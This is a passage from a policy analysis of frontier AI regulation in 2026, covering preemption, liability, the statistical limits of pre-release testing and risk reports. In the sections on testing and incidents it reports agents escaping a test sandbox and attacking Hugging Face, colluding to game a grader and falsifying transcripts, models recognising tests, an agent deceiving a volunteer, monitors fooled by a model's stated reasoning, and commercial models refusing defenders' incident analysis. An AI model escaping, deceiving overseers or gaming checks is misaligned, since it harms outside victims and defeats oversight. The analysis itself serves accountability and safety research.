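One objection to a government veto is that nobody yet has tests good enough to base it on. Amodei similarly argued that rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but regulators could know that a danger is real and still be unable to tell which models pose it.

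Inaccurate tests can lead the government to block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 new frontier models are dangerous, and a test identifies 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the government blocks every flagged model, it will block an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones per 100, so about two-thirds of the blocked models will be safe.

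Blocking may still be worthwhile. If each dangerous model would do 1 billion dollars of harm, the bottom of SB 53's scale, the government prevents 4.5 billion dollars of harm. This benefit exceeds the cost of blocking safe models as long as each one costs less than about 470 million dollars to block. A delay of a few weeks for further tests might well cost less than that, while a permanent ban on a leading model could cost far more. Poor tests are therefore a much better argument against permanent bans than against short delays.

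The example assumes that the regulator knows how often the test is wrong. If the test flags half of all safe models instead of a tenth, the break-even cost falls to about 95 million dollars. Regulators can estimate the false alarm rate by testing models that people have long used safely. Estimating how many dangerous models a test misses is much harder, because too few catastrophes have occurred to check the test against.

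A veto could also be abused for political ends. An administration that disliked a company could hold up its models for a month while a competitor took its customers, and classified tests would make this hard to prove. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks, require an outside assessment and add protections against favouritism. The outside assessment is the most useful of these if the assessor publishes its findings, because officials would then have to explain any departure from them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow private assessors a growing role, but would have the government approve them and keep its own authority to act if they fail.

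### Replacing state laws before a federal system works

For three years, the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws that specifically regulate model development, meaning that states could not enforce them. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the preempted rules, so the draft would probably override much of SB 53. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection and product liability.

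AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) interprets the draft as leaving "how AI is built to the builders". That phrase describes what the states would lose, but AI Central also notes that the draft has binding requirements for large developers.

The main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal law must displace state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. This makes sense for a small company selling in 50 states, but is less convincing for frontier models, because the companies concerned have revenues above $500 million and the three state laws are nearly the same. Latham & Watkins expects compliance programmes built for California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from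 the audit. Another state could still adopt a much stricter rule, which is presumably what developers worry about.

Opponents object mostly to the timing. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint describes preemption in more detail than how to measure a model's dangers. The states would lose their powers on the day the law took effect, but CAISI would need time to hire staff and develop tests. If that took 18 months, half of the Great American AI Act's three-year preemption period would pass before the federal system could do what the states had been forbidden to do. The draft's publication duties would partly offset this delay, since developers would still have to disclose much of what SB 53 requires.

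In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judges that, as written, its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. Anthropic would accept preemption only under a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also limit preemption to the specific function Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, also objects, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

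The Cato Institute points out that most of the draft's major provisions would eventually expire, including the preemption, the transparency duties and the statutory basis for CAISI. The states would then regain their powers, but they might be out of practice after three years, and the federal body that had taken over their work would have lost its statutory basis.

### Lawsuits and investigations after an incident

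Until Congress acts, courts and existing agencies will settle many disputes over who is responsible after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

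SB 53 fits this incident poorly. Unless the break-in caused death, injury or more than a billion dollars of damage, it can count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. California could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. A claim based on foreseeable harm avoids these definitions but raises the question of how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable. OpenAI could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. It is easier to argue that a company testing agents' ability to hack should expect some of them to try to break out of the test.

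The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In a deception case, it compares what a company told consumers with what the company did, so the rule, like SB 53, is hardest on companies that make specific promises. A company can break the unfairness rule without having promised anything, because a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

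The unfairness test is much like the Hand formula for negligence, and general enough to cover products nobody had imagined when Congress wrote it. It also applies to B and C. But the FTC has to work out what it means for AI one case at a time. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare relying on laws written for other purposes to the quick fixes programmers make to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to rebuild the rules and create a new expert agency.

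Cases are also slow. Mobley's is still undecided after more than three years. Developers have replaced their leading models several times in that period, so a judgment may concern a system that nobody sells any more.

Even a quick court judgment would not be enough to deter the largest harms. A developer just above the states' revenue threshold takes in just over 500 million dollars a year, about half the smallest property loss that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. If it caused a loss of 10 billion dollars, it would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so Shavell's analysis implies that the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

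## What tests before release can and cannot show

Lawsuits come too late to prevent the largest harms, so most laws and proposals for frontier models rely on someone testing a model before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that such testing has become harder to do reliably. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release often fail to predict what a model does in real use. The size of the gap depends partly on what the test measures.

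### Four kinds of test

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, has benchmarks for chemistry and biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models do better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. This suggests that the models have much of the knowledge a weapon maker would need, but it does not show that a novice could carry out the protocols in a laboratory.

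Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that models can answer some multiple-choice questions using shortcuts, which inflates the score. A score can also understate a model's ability if the benchmark is too easy. AISI reports that two recent models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its sets of hacking problems, where the longest takes 12 hours. That result shows only the minimum the models can do.

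In red-teaming, experts try to make the model fail and adapt each attempt to what they have learned. A single success proves that a safeguard can fail, but finding no failures proves much less, because the result depends on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of harmful requests that got past safety training when researchers put them in the past tense.

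An uplift study measures whether a model helps people do harm. Researchers typically give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. These studies come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but testing people is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. If 6 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 40 succeed without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 23. With a range that wide, the model could be useless or very dangerous. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons.

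Other tests put the model in situations where misbehaving would help it complete its task. For example, testers might give an agent an invented company's email account and a sales target that it can reach only by lying. They count how often it lies and infer how it would behave in a real company. Anthropic calls its frequencies from such tests a "rough ballpark", because its researchers searched for scenarios that cause failures and often tailored them to particular models. A model that lies in 20% of these tests may lie far less often in use. Another model may have a lower rate only because the testers didn't find the scenarios in which it lies.

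### How much a clean result rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

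| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure may never fail, but the trials can't rule out 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. That risk may be acceptable when a failure is a clumsy summary of clinical notes, but not when an agent could delete patients' records.

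The bound is even less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often run the same scenario many times. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the test is equivalent to only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%.

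More trials do not help if the tests leave out the situations that cause failures. Suppose that in 1% of real uses an agent finds a password someone left in a file, and that it misuses the password half the time. If no test includes this situation, the agent could pass all 1,000 trials and still fail in 0.5% of real uses. That is 50,000 failures in 10 million uses, although the trials seemed to rule out more than 30,000. A million more trials of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without making it more accurate.

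### Weak elicitation

A capability test can show only what the testers got the model to do, and they may not have given it enough time, tools or computing power. This problem is called weak elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of one such limit, the number of tokens an agent may use before the test ends. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

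The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, but other results also suggest that models can do more when they are allowed more tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones, so a developer that keeps using the same limit may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

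The choice of token limit could decide whether a safety framework applies. If a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that could complete a 10-hour attack, the same model would be exempt when tested with a limit of 2.5 million tokens but covered when tested with 50 million. Raising the limit doesn't improve scores on every test, though. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score stopped rising within the usual limit.

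### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, a response to testers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the words "I think you're testing me", and Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

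The models' verdicts on real conversations depended partly on which model had written them, so Li and colleagues applied a correction. A larger limitation is that Li and colleagues asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and one that does may not behave differently. But they cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to awareness, so the concern that awareness affects behaviour is more than speculative. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reproduces evaluation awareness in 37 open models and warns that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

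If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 200 of 1,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 150,000 failures in 10 million uses. The tester can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

Testers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one model mentioned testing so often that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of its alignment. The evaluator was probably right to decline, but a model that recognised the tests just as often without saying so might well have received a favourable assessment.

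Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. This is harmless if the model is right, but in 2026 several models wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

### Models that adapt to the user

In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that tested whether models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) had already studied models' ability to identify the people they talk to. Zhong and colleagues used 280 identities, split equally among well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each identity in the background information a coding assistant receives, such as an email address, and kept the tasks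 the same.

In the four tasks, Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also gave slightly lower grades, but did not refuse more or fewer requests.

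These average effects are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her requests as suspicious. In a wider comparison, 22 of 24 models from six families reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

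A developer's safety staff, or a well-known outside evaluator, may get different answers from a model than customers do. These findings do not show that a model hides dangerous behaviour from safety researchers. Much of what Zhong and colleagues measured is what models say about themselves, and the researchers describe the effects as not obviously harmful. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful for detecting that it has recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of transcripts, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

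Testers could use ordinary names and email addresses, which is easy but won't make an artificial task look real. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants evaluators to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). His objection is strongest for rare dangers, which a sample of ordinary conversations would hardly ever contain. To find common faults, a developer could sample its own employees' use of the model before anyone outside the company gets it.

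### The model tested and the product sold

Companies usually sell a model with added instructions, tools and software that lets it take several steps, together known as scaffolding. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests six models as office agents in simulated workplaces. Without scaffolding, they took unsafe actions in 0–4% of the relevant tests, but they completed at most 8% of their ordinary tasks. With full scaffolding, the top five completed 53–63% of the tasks, and the six models' rates of unsafe action rose to 7–23%. The low rates without scaffolding are weak evidence of safety, because the agents could do so little of their work.

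Scaffolding can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure while trying to solve hacking problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A test of the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the product's risk.

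Adapting a model creates the same problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on benchmarks. If a system provider gives a hospital's chatbot a friendlier manner, the developer's earlier test results no longer show how safe its advice is.

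A short testing window makes it harder to discover any of this. Testers need time to build a realistic set-up, notice problems with it, and rerun the tests. If each round takes ten days, a 30-day preview like the one in the White House framework allows three rounds. Long tasks are a particular problem. AISI estimates that an agent may need billions of tokens for work that would take a person a week.

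Investigations after an incident have the same difficulty. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent evaluator, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name. They also got a more complete set of transcripts after using their second draft to point out gaps.

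### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products and ran in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Agents escaped, attacked Hugging Face over several days, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

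METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. Many already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but wrongly thought they also had to hide how they had obtained it.

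The test also failed as a measurement. OpenAI wanted to know how well each agent could find and exploit flaws, but the agents worked together to deceive the grader. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Evaluators who rely on transcripts can't assume they are accurate.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations after such incidents, which would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the fixes would work. OpenAI has said that training probably reinforced some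 of the behaviour, but METR did not check this.

### Who should have prevented the harm

By almost every standard for assigning responsibility, OpenAI had the strongest duty to prevent the break-in. It controlled the models and the test environment, and it had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

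Preventing the incident would also have taken little effort. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have dealt with the tasks that seemed impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

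The test's designers had a smaller share of the responsibility, since they had no control over how OpenAI ran the test. They had unintentionally included unsolvable tasks, though METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. They could label doubtful tasks or let agents report broken ones.

Hugging Face owed its users ordinary security, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledges flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets, which it has since fixed. But the company could not have known that OpenAI was running a dangerous test. It detected the attack itself and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Developers that test models with the safeguards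 off could reasonably be expected to give victims of an attack a quick way around those safeguards.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), but a lack of malice has little bearing on whether OpenAI was negligent.

When a developer hires an outside tester, each may assume the other has taken precautions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations while using test environments run by Irregular, a security start-up. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model, Mythos 5, considered whether it was on the real internet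 and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

Either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the logs while they ran, but the earliest incidents went unnoticed from April until July. Anthropic says it is making changes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible rule for a developer. But a single check by Irregular could have protected more people. Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations while being tested with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

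Government testers need the same precautions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

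These incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the set-up. Anthropic found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found 1 in 12. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection. At Anthropic's rate, a tester who ran 1,000 independent trials would have about a 96% chance of seeing no harmful runs.

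Cutting a test off from the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, and perhaps easier for models to recognise. A tester can instead allow only the connections a task needs and stop the run when an agent tries anything else, which is roughly what AISI now plans. This costs more than a sealed or an open environment, and whoever runs the test should have to pay for it, because the people it protects don't know the test is happening.

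### What imperfect tests still catch

Defenders of testing can reply that a test can be worth running even if it misses some faults. AISI's exercise showed that a model would deceive a real person to complete a task, although nobody had told it to. Anthropic's review found that Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. That gives Anthropic a specific behaviour to train against. The 2025 tests for biological risk led developers to add safeguards even though the results were inconclusive.

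One observed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but even 1,000 successes don't prove that it can't. Test results are therefore much better grounds for adding a precaution than for removing one. A developer that finds and fixes three of ten serious faults has made its model safer, unless it then stops monitoring because the results look clean and misses the other seven.

If a developer trains a model until it passes a test it failed, the model may have learned to behave better or merely to recognise that test. To tell which, the developer needs to test the model on scenarios it has not seen in training. This is one reason developers' risk reports combine test results with other evidence.

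### Which tests each party can run

| Party | Tests it is best placed to run | What the others lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Versions still in training, the model's internal workings, and every update before release | The weights, the training records and the earlier versions |
| Deployer | Results for its own cases, and how its staff use them | Local records, and control of cut-offs and permissions |
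| Government | Tests based on secret knowledge of weapons or attacks, and compulsory comparisons between competitors | Classified information and legal power to demand access |

Only the developer can test a model throughout training, when faults may still be easy to fix. It can let outsiders do some of this work, as when AISI tests models with their filters off, but they depend on what the developer chooses to give them. Evaluators with good access can red-team and benchmark a model as well as the developer can, and sometimes better, because they may think of attacks the developer's staff would not.

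The best argument for the classified federal tests is that a government can use information about weapons that it would be reckless to share with a company. A government can also require every developer to take the same test with the same token limit, so that the results can be compared. A private evaluator could make that comparison only if every developer agreed. But few governments have enough specialists to test every product.

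A system provider should test the complete product, including the scaffolding, before selling it. But only the deployer can test whether the product works with the deployer's staff and records, such as the hospital group's shift codes.

A deployer's tests are weak because they cover few cases. If a hospital group checks 20 night nurses and finds no wrongly lowered scores, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

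## Managing risk after release and during internal use

A hospital group that checks its nurses' scores in March learns only about the tool it was using in March. In April, A may update the model, B may add a feature that reads applicants' social media profiles, and C may start using the tool to rank surgeons. If A and B make a total of 24 updates a year and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one serious fault that year is about 38%.

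A test tied to release also misses models that only the developer uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a February report, Anthropic explained that a model used internally to write much of a developer's critical code could insert security flaws or manipulate decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

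### Who has the information at each step

Risk management is a cycle, and in the hiring example each step needs information from a different mix of companies.

| Step | Question in the hiring example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Which applicants might the tool score wrongly? | A knows the model's weaknesses, B knows what it changed, C knows its own records |
| Judge | How often does this happen, and how much does it matter? | C knows whom it rejected; B can compare customers if they share results |
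| Reduce | Would retraining, a new parser or a lower cut-off help? | A and B know what a fix might break for other customers; C knows whether recruiters will follow a new rule |
| Monitor | Did the fix work, and has anything else gone wrong? | A sees API traffic, B sees scores, C sees hiring decisions and complaints |

If C notices the problem and only A can fix it, the cycle stops unless someone tells A. A developer that uses its own model internally has all of this information, but it can still fail to act on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April 2026 it froze changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated the flagged tasks only once they were fixed. Even so, human reviewers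 sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training for longer than they should have.

### How a risk report arrives at "low"

In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's August report describes its released and unreleased models as of 15 July 2026. It covers three dangers: misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

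The argument about misalignment starts with eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic then considers known misalignment, undetected severe misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

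When risk is estimated by multiplying several factors, one small factor can keep the whole estimate low. Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour, for example, but expects little catastrophic harm from it because the behaviour came from excessive effort to complete tasks. Anthropic is less confident that it could contain severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, so its argument about that risk relies on such misalignment being very unlikely.

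The weakness is that several of these factors depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If the claim is false, clean test results are weaker evidence of safety and monitoring is also more likely to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can evade oversight. If it can't, the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and the chance that safeguards then fail is 5%. If it can, the figures are 20% and 80%. The overall chance that hidden misalignment gets past the safeguards is about 1.6%. Averaging each figure across the two cases and then multiplying the averages gives less than 0.4%. Ratings in words, such as "low" and "somewhat likely", make it hard to see whether a developer has allowed for this shared dependence.

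Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop most harm from internal use in time. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm, many would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, staff would notice at least one, and they would then act. Each step is plausible, but if each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but changed the rating mainly because incidents in cybersecurity tests that summer had made it less certain. A rating can therefore rise because the models have become more dangerous or because the developer trusts its evidence less. The difference affects what the developer should do next, because better monitoring could resolve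 the uncertainty without making the model safer.

### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

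Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one. This is a more serious criticism than disagreeing with the rating, because a method that would produce a "low" rating either way provides little evidence that the risk is low. The full report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have known this without the review.

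Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each new model, and the evidence for it is getting harder to collect. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of extra information from Anthropic.

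In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to an article carried by Webull, Anthropic had concluded that its models did not meet the threshold for extra safeguards, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy.

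Experience after release can make up for some of these weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence isn't available on the day of release, and public use can never provide it for a model used only inside the company.

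METR also tried assessing companies instead of individual models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months.

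The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact private information or leave the project at any point without METR disclosing their departure. The option to leave silently is more worrying, because if a company with poor results had withdrawn, readers could have assumed that a report on the remaining companies was representative of the industry.

### Incidents that monitoring missed

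Anthropic's search for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face shows how long a developer can go without noticing harm done by its own models. The search began on 23 July 2026 and found the three incidents in Irregular's test environments the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have revealed the incidents.

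That search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found this set and a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic said in its September account that it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts only after this discovery. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic therefore found the fourth incident because it was preparing evidence for an outsider, and the much larger search mainly gave it a reason to think there were no more.

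METR gave its March opinion of Opus 4.6 before the January incident was discovered. The late discovery makes an absence of known incidents less reassuring, although the incident does not contradict what METR wrote, because it happened in a test and involved an early version.

Anthropic admits that its monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs, three of them isolated and four against the same target. A developer that checks a random 10% of runs, and recognises every incident it sees, has a 10% chance of catching an incident that occurs in a single run and about a 52% chance of catching at least one of the seven runs. Sampling is good for measuring common faults, but a developer that wants to stop rare, serious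 ones has to monitor nearly everything.

Reading every transcript isn't enough either if the monitor relies on the model's stated reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that examines a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim. Anthropic says a separate monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catches this behaviour. A check of network traffic would not depend on the model's reasoning and could have revealed the open internet connection before anyone was harmed.

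Anthropic at first trusted the models' reasoning too much. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models wrote that they believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, which was true, so it is unclear how often they would take such actions on real systems.

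The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. To catch this, someone needed to list every way people could reach the model and check that the filters were running on each. Testing the filters more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem.

### Reporting deadlines

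Once a developer knows about an incident, it may have to report it. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The 12-day difference between the main deadlines could matter during an attack that is still spreading, but it is a small part of the delay when an incident goes unnoticed for seven months. A duty to monitor would probably reveal such cases sooner than a shorter deadline would.

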